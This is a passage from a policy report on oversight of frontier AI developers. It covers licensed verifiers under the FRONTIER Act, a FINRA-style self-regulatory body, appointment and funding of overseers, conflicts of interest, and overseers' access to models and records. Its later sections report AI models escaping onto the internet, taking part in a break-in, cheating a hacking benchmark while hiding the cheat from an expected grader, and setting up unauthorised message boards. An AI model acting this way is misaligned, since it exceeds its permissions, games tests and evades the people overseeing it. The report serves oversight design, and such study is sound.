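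Each report goes to the Commerce Department and the developer at the same time, so the developer can't get it softened first. The developer then has 14 days to describe what it has done, or intends to do, about the recommendations, and the verifier has seven more days to say whether that is enough. If the verifier concludes that new information overturns an earlier favourable finding, it must report this within seven days. The Under Secretary can order an extra assessment at any time, for example after a serious incident.

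These rules might have helped in 2026. When OpenAI's models reached the internet without permission on 26 May, the company might have had to report a "loss of control", although the bill doesn't define the phrase. Commerce could then have ordered an assessment more than six weeks before the Hugging Face break-in. But OpenAI would have filed a report only if someone on the team that noticed the breach had recognised its importance and spoken up.

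Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* criticizes the July bill for giving whistleblowers no way to report violations. This is slightly overstated, because the bill lets any member of the public report a serious incident confidentially, but it doesn't protect employees who do so from losing their jobs.

The bill is vague about what happens when a developer ignores its verifier. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, notes that the June draft penalised a company for failing to hire an auditor or open its records, but might not have made it act on the auditor's advice. The July text fines a company that doesn't respond to a report, but still doesn't clearly require it to carry out the recommendations. The Under Secretary would have to write rules on when corrective action is compulsory, which could fill the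 gap. But Bullock warns that courts have become sceptical of agencies that read broad powers into such clauses.

Under the bill, a verifier that foresees an imminent catastrophe must alert the commerce secretary within 72 hours, and the secretary can then suspend the model. Fathom (2026), which supports the bill, wants the government to have more ways to make companies fix weaknesses before a catastrophe is imminent.

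### The November revision and OpenAI's blueprint

The July bill would have barred states from imposing new transparency, outside audit and incident reporting duties on frontier developers. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists the laws the bill targeted, including the Illinois law that requires audits. The federal verifiers that would have replaced those auditors did not exist yet. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, a nonprofit that promotes auditing of frontier AI, welcomed the bill but wanted state laws to stay in force until their replacements were ready, according to the office's *What They're Saying*.

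On 19 November Trahan published a summary of a revised version that would let stronger state laws stand (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). The revision keeps the licensed verifiers and still sets no binding federal safety standards, according to Hashim and colleagues. Obernolte has not formally signed on, though Trahan says the two are still talking. The thresholds and intervals in the table come from the July text, and the revision may change them. Schiff's MONITOR Act also relies on licensed verifiers.

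In June 2026, OpenAI published its own blueprint for a federal law that would require large developers to hire an independent third party every year to audit how well they comply with safety requirements, including their own frameworks. CAISI would test models before release but could not block them, and a developer could proceed if CAISI missed its deadline.

Under the blueprint, as in the July bill, federal law would replace state law. The Institute for Security and Technology thinks the main hazard is the order of events. Congress can cancel state laws with one sentence in a statute, but testing methods and enough certified assessors could take years to develop. In the meantime, developers could face no working rules at either the state or federal level.

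The institute also doubts that the annual audit would reveal much. A developer would write its own framework and public report, and decide what to redact. The auditor would check whether the company had followed the framework, but not whether the report was complete or the redactions justified. The FRONTIER Act does better here because it lets the government see the verifier's unredacted report and review redactions that look too broad.

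### Who would do the verifying

Supporters of licensing argue that if the law makes developers buy verification, investors and engineers will start firms to provide it, and competition will improve the methods. Freedman says in Fathom's statement on the bill that the verifiers would be "accountable for real-world outcomes".

With about five very large developers, a verifier might have only one or two as customers. Losing a contract could close the firm, which could discourage it from criticizing the developer in its report. The annual audits of smaller developers would bring in some more work. The bill also lets a verifier subcontract parts of an assessment, so one firm could handle governance and hire a specialist group for biology. This would make it easier for firms to enter the market but would not add customers.

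A shortage of verifiers could also delay the whole scheme. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write the licensing rules. Developers' duty to hire a verifier would begin up to a year after the first licence went to a firm with room for a client, so it would never begin if no firm qualified. Applicants would have to show that they are independent of the AI industry, a sensible condition that could nonetheless exclude some of the people who know most about frontier models.

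The verifiers would be less accountable than Freedman suggests. The July bill protects them from lawsuits over a catastrophe caused by a model they assessed, unless a victim proves by clear and convincing evidence that their wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. Without this protection, though, few firms could afford to become verifiers. Thomas notes that even the combined private insurers of nuclear power offer policies of only $500 million, half the bill's damage threshold for a catastrophic risk.

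The licence is therefore the main means of disciplining a verifier. The Under Secretary must revoke it if models that the firm verified turn out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the firm identified the problem and recommended a proper remedy, and the developer ignored the recommendation. This gives verifiers a reason to report problems. It may also encourage them to protect themselves by listing every conceivable weakness, which would make the serious ones harder to find.

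Catastrophes are rare, so a lax verifier could keep its licence for years by luck. The Under Secretary could catch it earlier only with staff who can tell good verification from bad. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* predicts that the implementing office would be unprepared and underpowered, since the bill dropped much of what the June draft had offered CAISI.

Even a good verifier needs records to check. *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* (Germer, 2026) argues that oversight begins too late unless companies make records as events happen. The July bill would require developers and verifiers to keep each assessment report and its supporting material for five years. But the verifier may arrive months after a test, and the supporting material can include the test's logs only if the developer kept them. Anthropic could find its April intrusions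 in July because it had stored the records of its test runs. A rule requiring every developer to keep such records would cost little and would help any overseer.

### How FINRA polices brokers

A single body that covers the whole industry would not have to compete for clients. Its supporters would model it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that regulates American brokerage firms. FINRA is a self-regulatory organisation, meaning that its industry funds it and a government agency supervises it. That agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), has overseen financial markets partly through such bodies since 1934.

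Brokerage firms have to join FINRA to trade securities. FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, and industry fees give it a budget of $1.3 billion, almost as large as the SEC's. It writes rules on how its members treat customers, supervise staff and keep records, but the SEC has the final say. As Thomas explains, a minor rule change takes effect as soon as FINRA publishes it, and the SEC then has 60 days to reverse it. A major change first needs public comment and the SEC's approval, which often takes a few months.

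FINRA examines its members, investigates suspected violations, and can fine or suspend members or permanently bar them from the business. A firm can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC and then to a federal court. Although FINRA is private, its decisions have legal force, and a firm can avoid them by resigning only if it also gives up its business.

The record of FINRA and its predecessor includes serious failures. In 1994 researchers found that Nasdaq dealers, whom the predecessor was responsible for supervising, were avoiding prices in odd eighths of a dollar, which kept the gap between buying and selling prices wide at investors' expense. The SEC responded by requiring more diverse boards, with seats for the public. FINRA and its predecessor also failed to catch Bernard Madoff, whose brokerage was a member, before his fraud collapsed in 2008. The SEC missed it too, despite repeated warnings,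 so the case is poor evidence that a government agency would have done better.

### The Hassabis plan and the Treasury's version

In July 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind published a plan to create a similar body for AI. Developers would at first volunteer their models for testing before release. Once the tests had proved effective, every model, foreign or American, open-weight or closed, would have to pass them before it could be deployed in the United States. The body could also coordinate an industry-wide slowdown if the dangers grew. Hassabis wanted it running before the end of the year, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*.

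Much of the plan's appeal is financial. Eastland and Cook report that Hassabis wants industry to pay for the experts and computing power that testing requires. An industry-funded body could offer much higher salaries than CAISI and would not have to ask Congress for money each year.

The heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and SpaceX praised the plan. Their support would make the body easier to start, since it would initially depend on their goodwill. But developers had reason to prefer almost any predictable system, even one with weak tests, to negotiating without an established procedure. Anthropic had spent two and a half weeks doing that to release its best models after the June export controls.

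The administration was working on something similar. In mid-July the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, was reviewing a plan for an independent regulator that would report to the SEC. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop the plan, and Trump had not yet seen it. Eastland and Cook found that it was still unclear what the regulator would test, who would pay for it and what the SEC would do. The SEC would have been a strange supervisor, because its staff understand securities markets well enough to judge FINRA's rules but have no similar knowledge of how to test whether a model could help build a biological weapon.

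There is no readily found public record that the administration adopted Bessent's plan or formally dropped it. Lau and colleagues report that by the end of July the White House was instead consulting developers on draft voluntary standards, which it had not published. In September Trump signed the Accord. Like the Hassabis plan, it has the companies agree on standards together, but it has no central body to test their models and no agency that can overrule the companies.

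### Companies regulating each other

Thomas, a Harvard law student, had made a more detailed proposal in April on the legal affairs site Lawfare. Congress would create an agency to supervise an AI self-regulatory organisation, which every company above certain thresholds would be legally required to join. The organisation would grow out of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that includes every major American developer except xAI. Member companies would pay fees, share the board with independent directors and lend technical staff to the committees that write the rules for audits.

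Thomas gives the example of a model that scores above a set threshold on the organisation's test for biological risk. The developer would have to run further tests and submit the results before deployment. If the results were inadequate, it would have to improve its safeguards or hold the model back. A developer that released the model anyway could face a fine or a suspension of the model. If the organisation did nothing, the supervising agency could go to court itself.

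The main argument for the proposal is that a common rule would delay all developers, whereas today one that tests for an extra month may lose customers to one that doesn't. Rival companies that agree on such a rule privately may break antitrust law, but Congress could let them set one through a supervised body, as it has for brokerages with FINRA.

The incidents of 2026 support Thomas's case. Anthropic searched its old test runs only after OpenAI's disclosure. By the end of September, Anthropic had reported four cases and Meta had disclosed an incident, according to Infosecurity Magazine. An organisation with every developer as a member could have told them all, the day after OpenAI's announcement, to search their logs. It might also have used a procedure like FINRA's for minor changes to require a second barrier around hacking tests within days.

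Critics fear that established companies would write the rules to suit themselves. Thomas replies that these companies already influence policy through private lobbying, and that a formal process with public comment would at least be visible. He also thinks compliance costs would not keep out new competitors, because a frontier model already costs billions of dollars to develop.

He is probably right about the cost, but a rule that costs little can still exclude competitors. The members might require every developer to be able to withdraw a dangerous model. A company that sells access through its own servers could comply easily, but one that lets people download its model could not. The rule might benefit both safety and the established companies' profits, and the supervising agency would have to decide which mattered more. The Institute for Security and Technology warns that a body which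 updates its own standards is always open to influence from the most technically capable party it deals with, which in AI is usually a developer.

The small number of members is another difficulty. FINRA can expel one of its 3,000 firms and lose little income. An AI organisation might have a dozen members, and suspending the largest would threaten its income and bring it into conflict with a company that has powerful political allies. Thomas accepts that this concentrates power, and wants strong independent directors, protection for whistleblowers and a supervising agency that is willing to intervene. He adds that a dozen companies are easier to watch than 3,000. But to overrule the organisation on a technical question, the agency would need evidence from outside the organisation and its members, so it would need some testers of its own.

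## Appointing and paying overseers

An overseer must be able to tell a powerful company that its safety tests are poor without losing its job. Whether it can depends largely on who appoints it, pays it and can dismiss it. Most people who have proposed an overseer for AI have said little about these rules, but older institutions show how some of the choices work in practice.

### Choosing and dismissing the people in charge

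Under the Justice and Security Act 2013, the prime minister nominates the members of Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee after consulting the leader of the opposition. Each House of Parliament then votes on the nominees from its own membership, and ministers cannot serve. Members serve until Parliament dissolves for an election, unless their House votes to remove them. They elect their own chair. In 2020 Boris Johnson's government wanted Chris Grayling as chair, but the committee chose Julian Lewis, another Conservative, with opposition votes. The party expelled Lewis from its parliamentary group, but he remained chair.

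The committee's funding is less protected. In 2025 its chair, Lord Beamish, complained that the Cabinet Office controlled the committee's staff and budget, even though the committee oversees some of the Cabinet Office's intelligence work.

British ministers appoint the heads of most regulators. A select committee can question the candidate but can rarely block the appointment. However, the chancellor needs the consent of the Commons Treasury Committee to appoint or dismiss the chair of the Office for Budget Responsibility, which produces the official economic forecasts. Parliament could give a committee the same veto over the head of an AI regulator at almost no cost.

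In the United States, the president nominates agency heads and the Senate confirms them, but the president can dismiss them without the Senate's consent. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) notes that, after the Supreme Court's ruling in *Trump v. Slaughter*, this applies even to agencies that Congress meant to be independent. The president could therefore immediately dismiss a regulator who delayed a model from a company the president favoured.

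Thomas therefore tries to secure independence through the board of the private body he first proposed in April. A nominating committee with an independent majority would propose candidates for the independent seats. Each candidate would need the votes of a majority of the industry governors and a majority of the sitting independent governors. The supervising agency could veto a candidate but would not have to approve one. Governors would serve staggered terms of more than four years so that no president could replace them all in one term. Only the board could remove them. With no sitting governors to approve the first independent members, Congress would have to name them in the statute or set up a special selection committee.

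The double vote should produce governors whom developers respect, but it also lets the industry's governors reject anyone likely to be strict with developers. They would have less reason to block candidates if the agency filled any seat left empty for, say, six months.

Protecting the board from the president also exposes it to a constitutional challenge. In *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI*, Morgan (2026) argues that people who enforce federal law exercise executive power, so the Constitution requires the president or another authorised official to appoint them and lets the president remove them. FINRA's staff write rules and punish brokers without such an appointment, and he concludes that FINRA itself is unconstitutional. Morgan is an advocate on the question, as a lawyer at the Washington Legal Foundation, which has made this argument in court in *Kielczewski v.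 SEC*. Thomas would have the supervising agency approve every rule and hear appeals, which deals with the separate objection that Congress cannot hand lawmaking to a private group, but not with Morgan's objection about appointments. If the courts came to agree with Morgan, an American overseer with enforcement powers could hardly escape the president's control, and a designer would have to rely on other protections, such as a duty to publish findings.

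### Who sits on the board

Hassabis's *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* calls for a board that includes independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. He told Axios that independent members should make up the majority, and that he had in mind winners of the Turing Award in computing, alongside people from industry and government. He has not said who would choose the members, how long they would serve or what would count as independent.

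In Thomas's design, technical staff write the rules, enforcement staff run the audits, and the board approves the rules and settles disputes. He therefore wants board members with political judgement and experience of challenging management, more like activist investors than eminent scientists. That seems right for most of the seats, but a board with no technical members would struggle to tell when its staff were wrong, and two or three scientists would not unbalance it.

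FINRA's board has 12 public governors and 10 from the industry, and Thomas wants public governors to have a similar majority, of two or three. His April version gave every developer its own seat. By July he had dropped this because a dozen company seats plus a larger number of independents would make the board too big to work. Member companies would instead elect a smaller number of industry governors, who would need votes from rival firms and so would find it harder to push rules that suited only their own company. Foreign developers would have to obey the rules but would get no vote.

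Nguyen and colleagues doubt that a public majority is enough to keep a board independent. They would also reserve seats for public-interest organisations and for allied governments, which might otherwise distrust an American body funded by the industry. If every member publicly declared their shareholdings, clients and job offers each year, people could at least see when members' interests had changed.

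The table compares the rules for five kinds of overseer. The last column follows the July text of the FRONTIER Act, which its sponsors may still change.

| Choice | Intelligence and Security Committee | Head of a US regulator | Board in Hassabis's plan | Board in Thomas's July plan | Licensed verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who nominates | Prime minister, after consulting the opposition leader | President | Open | Nominating committee for independents; developers elect the rest | The developer picks a firm |
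| Who confirms | Each House of Parliament | Senate | Open | Industry and independent governors separately; the agency can veto | Commerce Department, by licensing the firm |
| Term | One Parliament | No security of tenure | Open | More than four years, staggered | As long as the firm has a licence and a client |
| Who can remove | The member's own House | President, at will | Open | Only the board | Commerce can revoke the licence |
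| Barred interests and later jobs | No ministers | No decisions that affect own finances; one-year ban on lobbying the old department | Independent majority, not defined | No material business ties for independents | Firm must be independent of the AI industry |
| Money | Public | Public | Mostly industry | Levy on suppliers of computing power | Developer's fees |
| Source | Justice and Security Act 2013 | Morgan; federal ethics law | Hassabis; Axios | Thomas | FRONTIER Act |

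### When the developer picks its own verifier

The licensed verifier is the only one of the five whose income depends on the particular company it checks. The Institute for Law and AI (LawAI), a legal research organisation, considers this the scheme's central flaw. Its *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* starts from the promise behind regulatory markets, that competition between private verifiers will produce better standards.

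Competition among verifiers can lower standards, even though it was supposed to raise them. Under the FRONTIER Act and similar state schemes, a developer would typically choose and pay its own verifier, so verifiers would win business by pleasing developers. Some developers might want the most rigorous firm, but a developer in a hurry to release a model would prefer one that asks for less. Even an honest verifier therefore has a financial reason to give its client the benefit of the doubt.

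LawAI's alternative is to make developers buy liability insurance. An insurer that underestimated the danger would have to pay for the damage, so it would have its own reason to assess the developer strictly. In a related article, LawAI gives the example of fire insurance. A homeowner who fireproofs a house isn't rewarded for also protecting the neighbours, but a company that insures the whole street saves money whenever a fire doesn't spread.

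For this to work, insurers would need to know much more about AI than they do now. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* reports that they can't see which models their customers run or whether the controls that customers describe exist. Cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature, and insurers never developed a good way to verify such controls. Thomas adds that cyber insurers have recently reduced losses mostly by insisting on basic precautions, such as prompt software updates, which frontier developers presumably take already. An insurer's losses are also capped at the policy limit, so it has little reason to care how far the damage from a disaster exceeds that limit. Insurers would probably end up hiring verifiers themselves, which would still be an improvement because the verifier's client would lose money if the report were too lenient.

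Defenders of licensing can reasonably reply that the roles are separate. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* emphasises that one body builds the model, another tests it and the government sets the standard. A verifier therefore cannot offer a client a lower standard. If it misjudges whether a client meets the standard, it can lose its licence and with it every client, so a sensible firm would not take that risk to please one of them.

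Licensing removes the conflict of interest created when developers choose and pay their verifiers only if the government can spot a lenient report and the verifier can afford to lose a client, which is doubtful with so few very large developers. Freedman and Hadfield (Fortune, 2026) compare verifiers with public companies' auditors. But public companies also choose and pay their auditors, so the comparison shows that governments tolerate this conflict of interest, not that licensing removes it.

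According to LawAI, California's SB 813 failed this session, but Connecticut has enacted a pilot that lets a state department approve up to five verifiers, whose certificates would help companies in court without fully shielding them. Connecticut could use the pilot to compare verifiers that companies choose with those the state assigns.

### What happened when Gujarat changed who paid

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment of this kind in the Indian state of Gujarat. The law there required factories with a high potential for pollution to hire a private auditor, who measured their emissions three times a year and reported to the state regulator. The four economists worked with the regulator to change this arrangement for about half of 473 factories, chosen at random, and left the others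 under the old rules.

Under the old rules, factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, less than it cost to take the measurements properly, and some auditors evidently did not take them all. This happened even though auditors needed a certificate from the regulator, which they had to renew every two years and could lose for inaccurate reports. The rules also barred firms from auditing the same factory for more than three years in a row.

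For the factories in the new scheme, the researchers made four changes:

- They assigned an auditor to each factory at random, and the factory had to accept it.
- They paid the auditor from a central pool, at a flat fee of 45,000 rupees that covered the cost of the work.
- Engineers from independent colleges returned unannounced, typically within about ten days, and repeated a random 20% of the readings.
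- In the second year, auditors whose readings came closest to the repeat readings earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate earned 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the researchers also had the engineers repeat readings at factories under the old rules, and found that auditors had falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit. The auditors put only 7% of factories over the limit for airborne particles, while the engineers found 59%. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' particle readings fell just under the limit, where they would attract little attention.

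Under the new scheme, false reports of compliance fell by about 80%. In the same year, some firms audited some factories under the new rules and others not, and they reported more honestly where the new rules applied. The improvement therefore did not come simply from recruiting more honest auditors.

The factories also polluted less. Average emissions fell by 0.21 standard deviations, or by 0.11 to 0.14 when the researchers capped a few extreme readings. Most of the improvement was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest factories, while the share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. Duflo and colleagues think this is because the regulator often threatened to close factories that exceeded the limit tenfold, or cut off their electricity, but was much gentler with those just over it.

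The experiment could not separate the effects of the four changes, because the researchers introduced most of them together. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but this evidence is weaker because all auditors in the scheme became eligible at once. The study also lasted only two years, and over a longer period factories might have found ways to influence the engineers who did the re-checks.

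### From 473 factories to five developers

The old system's failure is the result most relevant to AI. Gujarat already had certificates, compulsory rotation and the threat of disqualification, which are roughly the protections that supporters of licensed verifiers rely on. They did little good while factories chose and paid the auditors and hardly anyone repeated the measurements. An American licensing scheme might not fail as badly, because its verifiers would be better paid and it would get much more public attention, but relying on the licence alone would still be unwise.

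Random assignment would be less effective with so few companies than it was in Gujarat, which had 42 audit firms in the first year. If only two firms were qualified to assess frontier developers, each developer would have a 50% chance of getting the one it would have chosen. Random assignment is useful because it takes the choice away from the developer, and the Commerce Department could do that without a lottery. The department should probably assign a verifier for several years at a time, since learning how a developer works takes months. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments for complicated clients for the same reason.

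They also note that a concentrated market can encourage honesty because each auditor has a valuable reputation to protect, but that American experience shows reputation is not enough without supervision. AI verifiers could fear losing a large client more than they fear a scandal.

Re-checks are the hardest part to copy, because much of a verifier's report would consist of judgements, such as whether a company's monitoring is adequate, and a second team could disagree in good faith. Test scores are easier to re-check. A government institute could rerun a sample of a verifier's tests on the same version of a model and compare the scores, just as two engineers can measure the same chimney and expect similar results. For judgements, Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical scheme that might help, in which the inspector's employer secretly changes something and sees whether the inspector reports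 it. A regulator could arrange for a few people at a developer to leave a known hole in a practice test environment, and then see whether the verifier found it.

Accurate reports also have to reach someone with the power to act on them. The owners of Gujarat's dirtiest factories had reason to fear closure. But an auditor under the AI Accord reports to the company's own board, so changing who pays the auditor might make the report more honest without changing the company's behaviour.

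### Other places to get the money

A pooled fund is the closest equivalent to Gujarat's central payments. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes that each large developer contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. Koivula and Tlaie estimate this at roughly $10 million to $50 million per company, similar to what large American companies pay their financial auditors. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, choose and pay the assessors, and move them to a different company after a set period. Contributions would grow automatically as companies build more data centres.

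Koivula and Tlaie would have the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry group, provide the initial funding. The fund could then start without a law, but a company could stop contributing after an unfavorable report. Nguyen and colleagues would write several years of funding and access to models, including internal ones, into one agreement so that a company could not quietly withdraw either.

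Thomas prefers a compulsory levy on companies that supply computing power, which would pass the cost on to users. Foreign developers that rent American servers would then pay too, and no single developer could threaten the overseers' budget. Congress would set a minimum and a maximum rate. The levy would not fully separate payers from developers, because Google is both a large supplier of computing power and a frontier developer, and Amazon and Microsoft have invested heavily in Anthropic and OpenAI. These companies' influence would matter little if the law fixed the rate and an independent body spent the money.

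Public grants involve no payment from the companies, but the funding depends on politicians. Grants suit research into testing methods, which no single client has much reason to fund, and governments can also use them to keep independent evaluators in business between contracts.

Philanthropy can pay for outside reviews of AI developers. METR, the nonprofit that reviewed the Hugging Face break-in with Redwood Research, has not accepted funding from AI companies, so it did that review of OpenAI without payment. Its money comes mainly from foundations and individual donors, with some from AISI and a small contract with the EU AI Office. It also refuses donations from employees of frontier developers. An earlier post by METR's founder, Barnes, described a looser policy that allowed such donations from people below the top ranks if they made up less than half of METR's funding.

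METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, according to its *Updates*. That is around seven times CAISI's annual budget, although donors may spread the money over several years. An evaluator can evidently fund serious work without charging developers, at least while donors are this interested in AI.

METR still depends on developers for access to their models and large amounts of free computing credit, either of which a company could withhold after an unwelcome report. Donors can also have interests in developers. METR thanks the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose money comes largely from Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic. METR's published bar on donations covers employees but does not mention investors. There is no sign that any of this has softened METR's work, but a law that relied on charitable evaluators would need to define acceptable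 donors.

Other nonprofits have different rules about whose money they accept. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute takes donations from current and former staff of frontier developers, provided they are not executives, according to Fortune (2026). Its founder, Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, says these donors "know where the bodies are buried" and want more accountability. He may be right about their motives, but many such employees own shares that would lose value if an audit went badly. The institute's funders also include Fathom, which campaigns for licensed verifiers, and the AI Underwriting Company, which has a commercial interest in audits becoming normal.

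Philanthropy is a good way to fund investigations that nobody has commissioned, but it is too unreliable to fund assessments that the law requires. Donors can lose interest, and the developer would still need an assessor.

### Moving between overseers and developers

People who oversee AI companies often come from those companies and may hope to work for them later. Koivula and Tlaie point out that a new recruit may also hold a former employer's shares and be unable to sell them yet. An overseer can keep the recruit away from that employer's models, but if there are five developers, this rules the recruit out of a fifth of the work. The recruit's reports on rival developers could also affect the value of the shares.

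In September 2026 British MPs confronted Matt Clifford, who had taken a job with the AI developer Anthropic while planning to remain chair of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). ARIA spends public money on high-risk research, much of it involving AI. Clifford had also advised the prime minister on AI and helped set up the taskforce that became AISI. Anthropic announced on 2 September that he would manage its relations with governments outside North America.

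ARIA does not oversee Anthropic, but it holds a commercial licence for the company's products, according to The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job*. Anthropic said that Clifford had no part in those dealings, and nobody has alleged that he did anything improper.

In her letter of 4 September about the Hugging Face break-in, Chi Onwurah also told the AI minister that Clifford's two roles created "a clear conflict of interest". According to the House of Commons copy, she asked what assessment the government had made, what would stop commercially valuable information from reaching Anthropic, and whether any conflict would be too serious to manage through recusal from certain decisions. Clifford decided to resign two days later. *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role* (Jones, 2026) reports that Onwurah called this the right decision but said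 important questions remained.

In the Business and Trade Committee's 7 September letter to the business secretary, *Resignation of Matt Clifford as Chair of ARIA* (2026), Liam Byrne asked the government to publish its assessment and say whether it would review the rules on moves between senior public posts and large technology companies.

The science minister, Chris McDonald, told Onwurah on 18 September that officials had learned of the job on 31 July and agreed safeguards in August (McDonald, 2026). Clifford was to stay out of decisions that could benefit Anthropic, and could not use what he learned at ARIA to help the company. Because he would remain in post until 6 November while the government looked for a successor, the department also barred ARIA from agreeing any partnerships with Anthropic in that time and required it to report every fortnight on how it was using the safeguards.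 McDonald also asked officials to consider stronger procedures for conflicts of interest.

He expressed confidence in the safeguards but did not answer Onwurah's question about conflicts too serious for recusal. That is the question the designer of an oversight body most needs to settle in advance. Recusal works for a board member with an interest in one contract, but it works badly for the chair of a body whose decisions often concern AI, and even less well for the head of an AI regulator, who would have to step aside from much of the job. The simplest rule for those posts is that their holders may not also have a paid role with a developer.

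A ban on joint roles would still have let Clifford join Anthropic immediately after leaving ARIA. Tom Brake of the campaign group Unlock Democracy objected that an official who takes detailed knowledge of AI policy to a company can weaken the government's position later. A cooling-off period reduces that problem, but the right length is hard to determine. When the former prime minister Rishi Sunak sought to advise Anthropic, the officials who vetted the job noted that he had not seen government information for 14 months, but they still found it hard to show that everything he knew was out of date.

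Staff who leave an overseer to join a developer would know sensitive things, such as which attacks a rival's safeguards had failed to stop. Such details may become outdated within a year as new models replace old ones, but knowledge of how the overseer chooses its tests could stay useful for much longer. Banning staff for a year from joining any developer they have assessed, and for longer from lobbying the overseer, would address most of the risk. The overseer should pay them during the first year, because specialists in frontier models have few other employers and an unpaid ban would discourage many from taking the job.

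## Giving overseers access to models, records and staff

Even an overseer with secure funding and no ties to the industry can't judge a test that the developer won't show it. Developers have so far decided for themselves what to show outsiders, and the amount varies widely.

### From published reports to a desk in the building

The table lists seven kinds of access, starting with the least intrusive. An overseer would usually want several at once but can skip some. For example, it could interview staff without using the model.

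| Access | What it adds about the developer's testing | What it can still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Published reports | Which tests the company reports, and how it gets from scores to a verdict | Tests and results that the company left out |
| The model through its ordinary interface | Whether outsiders get similar results | Abilities that the safeguards hide |
| The model without safeguards | Whether the company underestimated the model | How the company ran its own tests |
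| Test logs and training records | Whether a test measured what the company thought it measured | What staff made of the results |
| Internal messages | Who knew of a problem, when, and who objected | Anything people discussed only in person |
| Interviews with staff | Doubts and earlier incidents that the overseer did not know to ask about | Things people forget or are afraid to mention |
| A desk in the building | How staff work from day to day, and problems as they arise | Projects and files that the company keeps closed |

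An expert can learn a fair amount from a written report. METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report on AI speeding up AI research, and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about use of its model. METR thought the survey was weak evidence because of its sample size, framing and coarse questions, and because earlier METR research had shown that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

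But a reader can't tell what a company has left out. Anthropic partly addressed this problem when it gave METR (2026) the unredacted version of its report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. METR could then judge the redactions as well as the argument.

Access to the model lets an outsider repeat the company's tests, though safeguards can distort the results. For example, Astra's score on questions about biological weapons depended heavily on how OpenAI counted the model's refusals. An evaluator can avoid this problem by testing a version that doesn't refuse, but still learns nothing about how the company ran its own tests.

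Overseers need access to test logs. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examines ExploitGym, the hacking test that led to the Hugging Face break-in. ExploitGym gives a model software with a known flaw. The model has to use the flaw to break in and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it succeeded. Some tasks were impossible because nobody could break in through the flaw supplied. Agents given these tasks looked for ways to cheat, and within hours they had worked out how to generate the flags without breaking in.

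Because the agents believed the scoring system would read their transcripts and disqualify them, they didn't simply submit those flags. As METR understands it, OpenAI had not set up any such check. An agent that cheated could therefore have passed, and anyone who saw only the scores would have credited it with a skill it hadn't shown. An overseer of internal safety testing ought to find this kind of fault, and neither a system card nor access to the model would have revealed it.

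Interviews can uncover events outside the period the logs cover. Several OpenAI researchers told METR that the models had been setting up unauthorised message boards since at least May, although almost all the logs METR received began on 7 July. Internal messages might have shown who knew about the boards in May and whom they told, but METR's agreement did not cover that question.

With more time, an outsider can attack a safeguard instead of reading about it. A METR staff member spent three weeks trying to defeat some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems, and METR published the results in March 2026. In October it reported on a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI with someone from Redwood Research. Both exercises found new vulnerabilities.

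### METR's six days at OpenAI

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research reviewed the Hugging Face break-in. They agreed terms with OpenAI on 29 July, eight days after the company disclosed its part in the break-in, and arrived that evening. OpenAI had planned a two-day visit, but it invited them back for two more days at the start of August and another two in the middle of the month.

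The agreement limited them to seven questions. Six concerned the models involved, their instructions, their actions, their reasoning, whether they hid what they did and how they worked together. OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the design of ExploitGym had contributed. It also set the dates, 26 June to 13 July.

The review therefore excluded the unauthorised activity in May, the later break-ins to OpenAI's own systems, the effectiveness of the company's safeguards, its investigation and its planned repairs. METR could explain what the models had done, but the review did not cover most of what an overseer would want to know about OpenAI's conduct.

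Within those limits, OpenAI was generous. It handed over about 1,300 transcripts with the models' unedited reasoning and the contents of the agents' main message board, which held more than 70,000 messages and files. The reviewers spoke to nine researchers in some depth. They used roughly $400,000 of free computing credit, and by their last visit OpenAI allowed them to process data ten times faster than at their first. A government overseer would need a budget for computing, or would have to rely on similar favours from the company it was investigating.

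The reviewers could not use the research model that carried out most of the attack. OpenAI told them it had deactivated and encrypted the model and that its own researchers couldn't use it either. That was a sensible precaution after a break-in, but it meant nobody from outside could test whether the model would do the same thing again. They also had no direct access to OpenAI's systems and had to request each set of data.

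The transcripts were so long that the reviewers had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents. According to a shorter summary, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), these agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack and accounted for roughly 5% of the activity. The analysis agents wrote well over a thousand pages and made mistakes that the reviewers did not notice for some time.

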